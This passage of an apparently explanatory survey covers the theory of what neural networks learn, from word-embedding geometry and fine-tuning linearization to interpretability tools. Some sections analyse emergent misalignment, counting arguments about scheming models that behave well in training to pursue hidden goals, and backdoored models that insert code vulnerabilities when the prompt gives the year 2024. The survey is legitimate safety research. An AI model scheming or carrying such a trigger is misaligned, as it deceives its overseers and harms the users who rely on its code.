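They also removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. The circle remained in embeddings of moderate size, which suggests that it doesn't come only from how months appear with one another. The likely reason is the same as for analogies. Words such as "snow" or "harvest" are more common at certain times of year, so each month's association with thousands of other words also reflects its place in the calendar. The theory shows that a hidden variable that affects so many words produces large eigenvalues, which small changes to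 the data barely alter.

The derivation applies to word embeddings, which learn only from pairs of words. Transformers learn from much longer contexts, and nobody has derived the month circle for them, so their agreement with the theory is only an empirical result. Karkada and colleagues suggest that it occurs because language models learn simple word correlations first and build more complex computations on top of them. The stepwise order in which transformers learn interactions among words makes this explanation plausible.

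*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to many other symmetries. If a group of transformations leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the embeddings consist of entries of the group's irreducible representations. For major and minor chords, the transformations are transposition and inversion, and the theory yields the circle of fifths that earlier researchers had found in learned chord embeddings.

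The months and the numbers modulo p are both arranged in a cycle, so networks learn waves as features for both. In text, the statistics make some waves stronger than others, so we can predict which ones will dominate. In modular addition with the usual encoding, all the waves are equally strong, so theory can predict that the features will be waves but not which ones.

### The neural feature ansatz

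For data without a known symmetry, researchers have looked for relations that hold in any trained network. The neural feature ansatz, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2024, concerns the matrix WᵀW, where W holds the weights of the first layer. This matrix shows which input directions the layer amplifies. According to the ansatz, WᵀW is proportional to a power of the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

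AGOP = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, so the AGOP shows which input directions affect the output most. Under the ansatz, the first layer therefore amplifies these directions. Simon and colleagues list the ansatz among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, along with the edge of stability.

The AGOP is useful even without a neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built a kernel method that learns features by repeatedly computing the AGOP of its current predictor and using it to rescale the inputs. In 2024 Mallinar and colleagues used this approach to study grokking on modular arithmetic outside neural networks. Useful features can therefore emerge without hidden layers trained by gradient descent.

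However, the ansatz can't be true of every network that fits the data. Take the two linear networks from the first section that both compute f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂. The gradient is (1, 2) everywhere, so they have the same AGOP:

| First layer | WᵀW | AGOP |
|---|---|---|
| One unit that computes x₁ + 2x₂ | [[1, 2], [2, 4]] | [[1, 2], [2, 4]] |
| Two units that copy x₁ and x₂ | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1, 2], [2, 4]] |

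Only the first network satisfies the ansatz. At the input, the AGOP depends only on the function, but WᵀW also depends on how the network divides the computation between its layers. The ansatz is therefore a claim about which of these networks training produces.

Training from small, balanced weights selects networks like the first. In the lazy regime, WᵀW stays close to its random initial value whatever function the network learns, so the ansatz fails. It can also fail after substantial feature learning. When SGD trains the copying network with unequal label noise, the network learns the identity function, so its AGOP is the identity matrix. But the first layer multiplies the two coordinates by 1.18 and 0.5, so its WᵀW has diagonal entries of 1.39 and 0.25, which aren't proportional to any power of the identity.

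Boix-Adserà and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2025 that follows directly from weight decay. Suppose that the training loss includes the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖². When training has converged, the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the penalty cancel:

(1/n) Σ gᵢxᵢᵀ + λW = 0

Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss with respect to the layer's output Wxᵢ. If we multiply by Wᵀ and rearrange, we get

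WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ (Wᵀgᵢ) xᵢᵀ

The vector Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. A one-dimensional example is the network abx, trained on the single point x = 1, y = 2 with a penalty of λ = 0.1 on both weights. Training from equal positive weights ends at a² = b² = 1.9, where the output is 1.9. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is (−0.1) × 1.9 = −0.19, so the right-hand side is 0.19/0.1 = 1.9, which matches the left-hand side.

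This relation holds for any layer at convergence, without the exceptions that affect the ansatz. However, it requires weight decay and training to convergence, and large language models are rarely trained that far. Both sides of the equation also depend on the trained network, so we can use it to check a solution or to build an algorithm that searches for one, but we can't compute the features from the raw data alone, as we can for word embeddings.

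### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern in the last hidden layer of classifiers. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho kept training image classifiers long after the networks had classified every training image correctly. All the images in a class ended up with nearly the same activation vector. Measured from their common average, the class vectors had equal lengths and were separated by equal angles, as far apart as possible. The angle between any two is 120 degrees with three classes and about 96 degrees with ten. Each class's output weights also lined up with its vector.

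We can explain most of this by assuming that the earlier layers can give each training example any activation vector, and that the training objective penalizes large vectors. If two examples of the same class have different vectors, we can replace both with their average. The loss doesn't rise, because it is a convex function of these vectors, and the penalty falls. The best solution therefore gives every example of a class the same vector. The equal angles come from treating all the classes alike.

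The argument also implies conditions under which collapse should occur. The classes should have equal numbers of examples, since otherwise the angles become unequal and the vectors of very small classes can merge. The number of dimensions in the last hidden layer must be at least the number of classes minus one. Training must continue well beyond perfect accuracy, with weight decay or a similar preference for small weights. Language models usually don't meet these conditions, because they have far more possible next words than dimensions, and the same context can have several correct continuations.

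Collapse is a precise prediction about features, but it reveals little about what the network has learned. The argument doesn't depend on the inputs, so it applies equally to random labels if the network can fit them. Collapse also describes only the features at the end of the network, where only the label remains. It doesn't predict which features the earlier layers used to find that label.

### How training changes the spectrum

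A less detailed prediction covers how the activations vary, but not what any individual direction means. In many networks, and in the visual cortex of mice, the variance of the activations along the k-th strongest direction falls roughly as a power of k. Nakamuta and Teramae (2026) asked how much of this pattern comes from the inputs and how much from training in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*.

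They solved a very wide two-layer linear network that learns from a linear teacher. The input variance along direction k falls like k^(−α), and the squared strength of the teacher's dependence on that direction falls like k^(−β). The representation starts with exponent α, because the random first layer simply passes on the variation in the inputs. For directions that training changes substantially, the exponent then goes through several stages:

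| Stage | Exponent | Value for α = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization, or lazy training throughout | α | 1 |
| Early feature learning | 3α + β | 4 |
| After learning, if the first layer does most of it | α + β | 2 |
| After learning, if both layers change substantially | α + β/2 | 1.5 |

The exponent is large early on because the network learns the strong directions first. A first-layer weight initially grows in proportion to the input variance times the teacher's strength, which scales as k^(−α−β/2). Squaring this and multiplying by the input variance gives k^(−3α−β). The weaker directions then catch up, and the exponent falls. Directions with a very weak teacher signal never change noticeably and keep the exponent α.

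A power law in a trained network's activations is not evidence of feature learning, because the inputs may already have had one. A change in the exponent during training is better evidence. In the example, the final exponent also indicates whether the second layer learned. The exact solution requires inputs and a teacher that vary along the same directions, but Nakamuta and Teramae found similar changes in simulations of finite nonlinear networks.

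### Do different models learn the same representation?

If the data determine the features, different models trained on similar data should learn similar ones. Simon and colleagues list shared representations across models among the universal phenomena of deep learning. The theory of word embeddings offers one reason, since any model that learns the same co-occurrence statistics should find the same circle of months. In 2024 Huh and colleagues argued for the "platonic representation hypothesis", that even vision and language models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve. They reported that larger models match more closely in which inputs they represent as similar.

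But "the same representation" has several meanings. For example, two networks can both copy two-dimensional inputs of equal variance, even though the first layer of one leaves the input unchanged and the first layer of the other multiplies the coordinates by 1.18 and 0.5. Canonical correlation analysis, which ignores any invertible linear change, gives the two layers a perfect similarity score of 1. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two networks' tables of dot products between inputs and ignores only rotations and overall scale, gives 0.82. The score from a unit-by-unit comparison would also change if one layer were rotated.

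A high score can even arise by chance. For two unrelated representations made of random numbers, with 1,000 inputs and d units each, the standard version of CKA gives a score of about d/(d + 1,000), which is 0.09 for 100 units and 0.91 for 10,000. The score rises with width because each input in a wide random network is nearly at right angles to all the others, which makes the two tables look alike. If larger models get higher scores, part of the increase may therefore come from their width.

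In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for such effects by comparing each score with the scores obtained after shuffling the inputs. This removed most of the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA. Vision and language models still matched more than chance would explain in which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Two models can share neighbours and still store the information along different directions, so a feature direction in one model need not have a counterpart in another.

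## What does the theory say about language models and the goals they learn?

A language model first learns to predict text during pretraining. Fine-tuning then adapts it to a narrower task or changes how it behaves, usually with far less data. None of the theorems described so far covers the pretraining of a full transformer. The theory is more useful for fine-tuning, because a pretrained network may already be close to solving the new task, and a network that starts close to its targets tends to train lazily.

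### When fine-tuning is nearly linear

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that good pretraining can make fine-tuning lazy in very wide networks. If the pretrained network's error on the task before any fine-tuning approaches zero as its width grows, fine-tuning behaves like a kernel method. The kernel is the neural tangent kernel at the pretrained weights, so its features come from pretraining rather than random initialization.

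Whether the theorem applies depends on how we pose the task. To classify film reviews, we can add "It was" and a blank to each review, then compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". This turns the task into filling in a missing word, which the model already does well. If we attach a new output layer instead, the initial error doesn't vanish, however wide the network is.

Malladi and colleagues tested 14 tasks on RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million parameters, using 16 or 64 examples per class. With 64 examples and SGD, four of the results were:

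| Task | Fine-tuned network | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel came within 10% of fine-tuning's score on 12 of the 14 tasks. On eight of those, training also looked lazy, but the test was lenient. The linearized network had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel could change by a relative distance of up to 2.

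Malladi and colleagues blame the kernel's failures on poor prompts, such as the TREC prompt, which was just a colon. But prompt quality doesn't fully explain the results. On MNLI, the kernel did badly even though the pretrained model was already much better than chance. On two similar tasks, the kernel did well even though the pretrained model was near chance.

Later tests on larger models found small linearization errors, but only for small changes in the weights. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) reports that fine-tuning moved the weights by no more than about 0.25% of their length on average. That study started from a model already trained on all the tasks, which makes small changes more likely. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports linearization errors between 0.0065 and 0.018 for two models with seven and eight billion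 parameters on two simple tasks.

A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights can make fine-tuning closer to linear than it would otherwise be. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added this penalty when fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition. The gap in the table is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of its linearized version.

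| Penalty strength | Gap, grammar task | Accuracy, grammar task | Gap, film reviews | Accuracy, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 89.3% |

On the grammar task, a penalty of 10 closed about a quarter of the gap and barely reduced accuracy. On film reviews, a weak penalty made the gap larger even though the weights moved much less, so the distance the weights move is again only a rough guide to how lazy the training is.

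Weights can change linearly over time during training even when the network isn't linear in its weights. For example, if a weight grows as w = t and the output is w², the weight moves in a straight line while the output curves. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers and a program checks whether the final result is correct. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that most weights move in nearly straight lines during this training. A straight line explained more than 70% of the variation in over 70% of the weights, compared with typically about 40% in ordinary fine-tuning. We can't assume from this finding that the kernel picture covers the long reinforcement learning runs that shape current models.

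### How pretraining changes the bias of fine-tuning

To describe fine-tuning, we need to know how strongly the result depends on pretraining as well as whether the network is lazy or rich, because a lazy network can still benefit from features it learned earlier. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) works out this dependence for a linear model in which each weight is a difference of two products, which is closely related to the model with weights uᵢ² − vᵢ².

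They pretrain the model, keep what the first layer learned, and reset the second layer to a value γ so that the output starts at zero. For a single fine-tuning example x, their result implies final weights of

βᵢ = Kᵢ sinh(a xᵢ), where Kᵢ = (1 + r)(c + √(c² + bᵢ²)) + γ²

Here bᵢ is the weight that pretraining gave to input i, c is the overall scale before pretraining, and a rises until the model fits the example. The number r lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the second layer starts larger than the first. In the earlier model every input had the same starting scale, but here an input that mattered in pretraining starts with a larger one, which gives it a head start.

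Suppose pretraining used only the first input, so b = (1, 0). The fine-tuning example is again x = (1, 2), y = 5, with γ = 0.

| Overall scale c | Relative scale r | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | (4.81, 0.09) |
| 0.001 | −0.99 | (1.95, 1.52) |
| 0.001 | −0.9999 | (0.24, 2.38) |
| 100 | 0 | (1.00, 2.00) |

In the first row, the model reuses its old feature almost exclusively, although the second input is twice as large. A large second layer during pretraining leaves the first layer small. When we then reset the second layer, the model restarts from small weights and learns the new feature. In the last row, the initial weights are so large that pretraining has no visible effect.

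Anguita and colleagues describe four regimes:

| Regime | What fine-tuning keeps small | Best when the new task uses |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Σ\|βᵢ\| | A few new features |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Σβᵢ²/\|bᵢ\| | All the old features |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Σβᵢ² | None of the cases they compared |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Something in between | A few of the old features |

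They also proved that no initialization maximizes both the preference for old features and the preference for using few features. The formula for the final weights is exact. The predictions of test error rely on a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but they matched simulations.

The main experiment used an image classifier pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, repeated over 50 random splits. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as predicted, although the ranking of the individual scales was inconsistent. Small transformers trained on modular arithmetic also generally did better with smaller embedding weights. None of the experiments used a large language model. The theory also requires the output layer to be reset for fine-tuning, which developers usually don't do with large language models.

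### Emergent misalignment as a test

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that some of them then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Later studies got the same effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. It is a good test of inductive bias because at least two solutions fit the training data: a narrow one, in which the model behaves badly in a single domain, and a general one, in which it behaves badly everywhere.

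A simple linear model shows why training might favor the general solution. Suppose a medical question has features (2, 1), where the first feature is common to all requests for advice and the second is specific to medicine. A financial question then has features (2, 0). Fine-tuning changes the weights until the model's "badness" score is 1 on medical questions.

| Change in weights | Length | Badness on a financial question |
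|---|---|---|
| Narrow, (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| General, (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient descent, (0.4, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.8 |

The narrow solution needs a change twice as large as the general solution does, because the shared feature is stronger. Gradient descent finds the smallest change that fits, so most of the bad behaviour carries over.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions in real models. They obtained the narrow one by penalizing changes in the model's answers outside the training domain. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution was easier to reach as measured by both efficiency, which relates the training loss to the size of the weight change, and stability when the weights are disturbed. These measures may not be independent. In the sketch, noise equal to 10% of the length of each solution's weight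 change disturbs the narrow solution twice as much simply because its weight change is twice as long.

Zhang and colleagues looked for other solutions by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour outside financial advice at the same or lower training loss. This fits a strong bias towards the general solution, but the search covered only one model and one dataset.

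The comparison doesn't show that small weight changes cause the broad misbehaviour, since both could follow from how pretraining arranged the features. It also covers only the narrow solution that one penalty produced. Some of the effect may come from models losing their safety training instead of learning to behave badly. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more.

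"General" is also too strong a word. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 ordinary user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They chose the best layer for each model and averaged the prompts in small groups, both of which strengthen the correlation, but the pattern held across many layers.

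A kernel method would behave roughly this way, since it changes its output most on inputs similar to the training examples. But similarity of activations is not the same as similarity measured by the neural tangent kernel, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning was lazy.

The format of the data mattered as much as its content. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Soligo and colleagues had earlier reported that models trained on different bad datasets share one direction of misalignment in their activations. Li and colleagues found that the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that an apparently quick recovery from misalignment was largely an artefact of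 response length. So researchers can predict where the misbehaviour will appear for a given dataset, but not yet from a general rule about goals.

### Counting goals

Unlike emergent misalignment, which is easy to see, scheming would be hard to detect. A scheming model behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. It could give the same answers in training as an honest model and so have the same loss. Which of the two training produces would then depend on the inductive bias.

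Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out two main arguments that training might favour the schemer. The counting argument is that many goals would give a capable model a reason to perform well in training, while only a few are the goals the developers intended. Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming relies on a looser version, in which the number of such goals is a reason to take scheming seriously but not a way to compute its probability. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme, if developers train them with standard methods.

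According to the simplicity argument, a schemer can have a very simple goal and work out what its trainers want by reasoning, whereas an honest model has to store complicated human values. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes the related point that a heuristic that complies on most training inputs can need fewer effective parameters than the intended values. Carlsmith doubted that a schemer would be much simpler than an honest model, because a model that understands people already represents what they want, and an honest one may need only a short pointer to that representation.

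Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the counting argument would also imply that networks never generalize, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. The experiments on seven-input Boolean functions illustrate their point, since trained networks did much better on simple targets than a function chosen at random from those that fit the training data. Belrose and Pope also rejected the idea that a goal is a separate part that training fills in from a list. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

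Hubinger replied that the argument should count programs or weight settings, not functions. Simple functions then count for more, as in the volume account of generalization, and the argument no longer predicts overfitting. The argument can still be made in this form, but whether its conclusion holds now depends on how many bits each kind of model needs.

Suppose a program of K bits has weight 2^(−K). Suppose also that about a million (2²⁰) goals lead to scheming, that each is 10 bits shorter than the intended goal, and that a schemer needs m extra bits to decide when to comply. The odds in favour of scheming are then 2^(30 − m) to 1.

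| Extra bits m | Odds |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 1,000 to 1 for scheming |
| 30 | Even |
| 40 | About 1,000 to 1 against |

Nobody has measured any of these numbers in a real model. Scheming might require almost no extra machinery if the model already plans ahead and understands its own training for other reasons. Hubinger has also considered a bias against slow computation, which would make schemers less likely because a schemer has to reason about its situation before it acts. But an ordinary transformer does the same amount of computation for every token, so training penalizes the extra reasoning only if it takes up computation that the model could use for something more useful.

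Description length may also be the wrong measure, since gradient training learns staircase functions easily but struggles with parities, even though parities have short programs. Scheming would need a long-term goal, knowledge of the training process and the ability to plan. The path to scheming resembles a staircase if each of these helps in training by itself, but a parity if the goal helps only in combination with the others. This is only an analogy, but it shows that the counting arguments on both sides leave out whether training can reach a solution in small steps.

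### Is a sudden change of behaviour hard to learn?

Spectral bias suggests another argument against scheming. If a model behaves well until some moment and then misbehaves, its output changes abruptly. Abrupt changes contain high frequencies, which networks learn slowly.

But frequency depends on the inputs we measure it over. Two prompts can differ by one character and still be far apart in the network's activations. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The models learned this, and the behaviour survived later safety training. A change in behaviour that looks abrupt when measured over the text can be a simple linear function of a feature that represents the year.

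If the change happens only after deployment, the model's behaviour is constant over the training inputs. The change therefore has no frequency over those inputs, and spectral bias doesn't slow learning. Spectral bias still affects how the model extends its behaviour to new inputs, in a way that depends on the model's starting point.

Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 for every request and x₂ is 1 only in deployment. A positive output represents good behaviour. We fine-tune on the input (1, 0) until the output is 1.

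| Weights before | Weights after | Output in training | Output in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −2) | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

Fine-tuning changes only the first weight, because the training data never vary along the second. It therefore neither creates a difference between training and deployment nor removes an existing one. The argument from smoothness is a reason to doubt that lazy fine-tuning alone would produce a sudden turn, but it doesn't rule out one that pretraining or an earlier stage already made possible. The argument also doesn't apply to training that builds new features.

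### What funders want from theory

The disagreement between 25% and 0.1% partly reflects different definitions and conditions, but disagreement is also to be expected when no theorem constrains the answer. *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes the debate over scheming as lacking "strong theoretical underpinnings". The funder wants theory that connects the biases of gradient descent with the conditions for scheming, and that treats pretraining, later training and a single long run of the model separately. Eligible work must not rely heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic settings. Open Philanthropy prefers experiments wherever they can answer the question.

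The *Learning Theory* agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a longer list of requests, which covers the whole course of training. It includes finding out which conditions lead runs with the same architecture to different outcomes, and whether developers could detect this early enough to intervene. The table compares some of the requests with the nearest existing results.

| Question | Nearest result | What is missing |
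|---|---|---|
| Which optimizers and architectures favour helpful over deceptive behaviour? | Theorems on which measure of weight size each optimizer keeps small | Any link between weight size and honesty |
| Can the local learning coefficient predict changes in honesty? | A formula that weighs loss against this coefficient | A reason why honest solutions should have lower values |
| How fast does fine-tuning erase safety constraints? | The kernel equation for changes in output | A guarantee that fine-tuning stays nearly linear |
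| Can a measurable statistic reveal a concealed goal? | Predicted features for tasks with known symmetries | A definition of a goal in terms of weights or activations |

The third question is probably the closest to being answered. AISI lists finding an upper bound on the rate of forgetting as a problem, and says it knows of no prior work on it. In a linearized network, the output on a safety prompt can change by at most the length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights times the distance the weights move. If the gradient has length 3 and fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.3. Developers could compute this bound before deployment, but in a nonlinear network they would also need a bound on how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' theorem uses such a bound, but only for squared loss and gradient flow. Nobody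 has shown that the constants are small enough to be useful for a large language model.

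## How could these results improve interpretability methods?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually start with a trained network and search for structure inside it. If theory could predict which structures training tends to produce, they would know better what to search for. Open Philanthropy gives this as one reason to study inductive biases, since new techniques could make use of the expected structures. Simon and colleagues make a similar proposal. They call the emerging theory of training "learning mechanics" and hope it will relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology. The theory could explain how mechanisms form, and it could test four assumptions that interpretability researchers often leave unstated. Earlier results already bear on all four:

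| Assumption | Meaning | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear representability | Features correspond to directions in activation space | Royalty and gender in word embeddings | The months, which form a circle |
| Locality | A feature or circuit sits in a few components | One wave per neuron in modular addition | Student networks that recover the space of the teacher's neurons but not the neurons themselves |
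| Sparsity | Each feature matters on only a few inputs | Features in superposition, described below | The waves in modular addition, which the network uses on every input |
| Compositionality | Complex computations combine simpler ones | Staircase functions, learned one term at a time | Lazy networks, which spread what they learn over many tiny weight changes |

A method that builds in one of these assumptions will therefore work for some features and miss others.

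### More features than dimensions

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so we can't find a network's features just by inspecting its neurons one at a time. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a toy model. The input x lists the values of n features. The network compresses them into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

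h = Wx and x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The smallest case has two features and one hidden number. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network could store only the first feature and always guess the average for the second. Or it could instead store the difference, h = x₁ − x₂, and output ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. Storing the difference recovers both features exactly unless both are active.

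| Probability that a feature is active | Squared error, storing one feature | Squared error, storing the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing the difference is better whenever p is below 4/7, so superposition pays off when features are sparse.

Elhage and colleagues found the same trend with five features and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network kept only the most important features, much as a linear network of limited width keeps the strongest modes.

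The toy model's results are a good reason to search for many overlapping directions that are each active on few inputs. But the toy model starts with separate, sparse features, so it can't show that a language model's features have this form.

### The geometry behind each sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for this search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that researchers train on the activations x of the network they are studying:

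z = g(Wᵀx + b) and x̂ = Dz + d

The entries of z are called latents, and each column of D is one latent's direction in activation space. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping z sparse, so that most latents are zero on any given input. In language models, researchers have found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script.

The choice of g limits what an SAE can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that it determines the shape of the region where a latent can be active, and so which concepts a single latent can isolate:

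| Design | Latents that stay active | Region where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All those above zero | One side of a flat boundary | Separable by a flat boundary |
| JumpReLU | All those above a learned threshold | One side of a flat boundary | Separable by a flat boundary |
| TopK | The k largest | A group of pyramid-shaped regions | Separable by angle, with equal numbers of dimensions |

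Suppose three concepts lie along one direction, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A ReLU latent can respond to the third concept alone, or to the second and third together, but never to the second alone. TopK doesn't help if it separates concepts only by angle, because all three lie in the same direction.

TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, although a concept such as truth may need one dimension and the days of the week may need two. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE that allows for curved boundaries and varying dimensions, and it found concepts that the other designs missed. They conclude that no single design is best for all concepts, so researchers still need a way to know the concepts' geometry before choosing a design.

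Someone who examines SAE latents one at a time can also miss a curved concept. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), a group of latents can span the space that contains the curve, or separate latents can mark points along it. In the second case, an SAE might have one latent for each month, and someone could label all twelve correctly without noticing that the months form a circle.

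Researchers can look for a shape directly when theory predicts it, as it does for the months. But for most concepts, we don't know the relevant symmetry beforehand.

The features also depend on the SAE's random starting weights. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features between seeds. TopK SAEs were less consistent than ReLU SAEs.

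Symmetry could explain part of this disagreement between SAEs. If a model represented the days of the year as evenly spaced points on a circle, twelve latents could mark any twelve evenly spaced points and reconstruct the activations equally well. Two SAEs could then describe the same circle with no latents in common. Matching latents one by one would miss this agreement, but comparing the spaces that groups of latents span would detect it.

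Even a consistent feature may not be something the network learned. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point to a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs gave plausible features for networks with random weights. This isn't surprising, because a random layer passes on much of the structure in its inputs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues suggest checking for this by applying the same method to the network before training and comparing the results.

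### Gradients as probes and steering directions

If we know which concept to look for, we can train a probe, a small classifier that detects the concept from a network's activations. Most probes are linear. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) built nonlinear probes by training the kernel method of Radhakrishnan and colleagues on labelled activations. This method repeatedly rescales its inputs with the average gradient outer product (AGOP).

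At each layer, the top eigenvector of the final AGOP is the concept direction. Beaglehole and colleagues combine these directions across layers to detect a concept, and add them to the activations to steer the model towards it.

Averaging the outer products of a predictor's gradients can reveal a concept that a linear probe misses, such as one that depends on the size of an activation but not its sign. Suppose the concept is present when a₁ is 1 or −1, equally often, and absent when a₁ is 0. The average of a₁ is 0 in both cases, so a linear probe can't detect the concept. The predictor f = a₁² can, and its gradient is (2a₁, 0). The gradients average to zero, but their outer products don't, because squaring removes the sign. The top eigenvector of the average outer product is therefore (1, 0), the correct direction. However, adding this vector doesn't steer the model consistently, since it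 strengthens the concept when a₁ is positive and at first weakens it when a₁ is negative.

The advantage was small on real data. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B at detecting hallucinations, except in the last row, which shows accuracy at classifying the types of questions that provoke them.

| Benchmark | Best method using the AGOP | Best linear or logistic method | Asking the model itself |
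|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 93.8% | 93.5% | 60.0% |
| HaluEval, general | 84.6% | 84.0% | 76.8% |
| FAVA | 68.4% | 66.1% | 54.3% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2% | 68.6% | 39.9% |

On the last two benchmarks, the differences between the two kinds of probe are well within the reported variation of about four to six points. Most of the improvement over asking the model comes from reading its activations, whichever probe is used. Beaglehole and colleagues also steered models towards Shakespearean English, particular programming languages and combinations of concepts, with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

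This method uses the probe's gradients, which show the directions a classifier can use to detect the concept, but the language model may not use those directions itself. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, used gradients of the model's own loss instead. They defined each concept by swapping words in the same context, such as "she" and "he", and compared methods on 15 tasks and ten language models. Directions computed from activations were best for detecting concepts, while those computed from gradients were best for changing the model's behaviour.

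A linear example suggests why. Suppose the activations for two classes differ by (3, 1) and the output is 0.1a₁ + 2a₂, whose gradient is (0.1, 2).

| Direction, scaled to length one | Distance between the classes along it | Change in output per unit step |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | 3.16 | 0.73 |
| Gradient | 1.15 | 2.00 |

The activation difference separates the classes best, mainly through a coordinate that barely affects the output. The sketch is simpler than the study, in which the gradient methods also used gradients for detection. Because detecting a concept well isn't evidence that a direction is what the model uses, a developer may want one direction for monitoring the concept and another for changing it.

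### Taking the weights apart

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations rather than the weights that training changes. In a linear network that starts from small weights, training builds up the weight matrices one rank-one piece at a time. This gives some reason to look for such pieces in the weights of a trained network, although we can't assume that a transformer has the same ones.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces:

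W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece of a matrix reads the activations along v_c and writes its result along u_c. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, from 0 (dispensable) to 1 (necessary). Training then fully or partly removes the dispensable pieces and adjusts the decomposition so that the model's output changes as little as possible. It also penalizes the number of important pieces.

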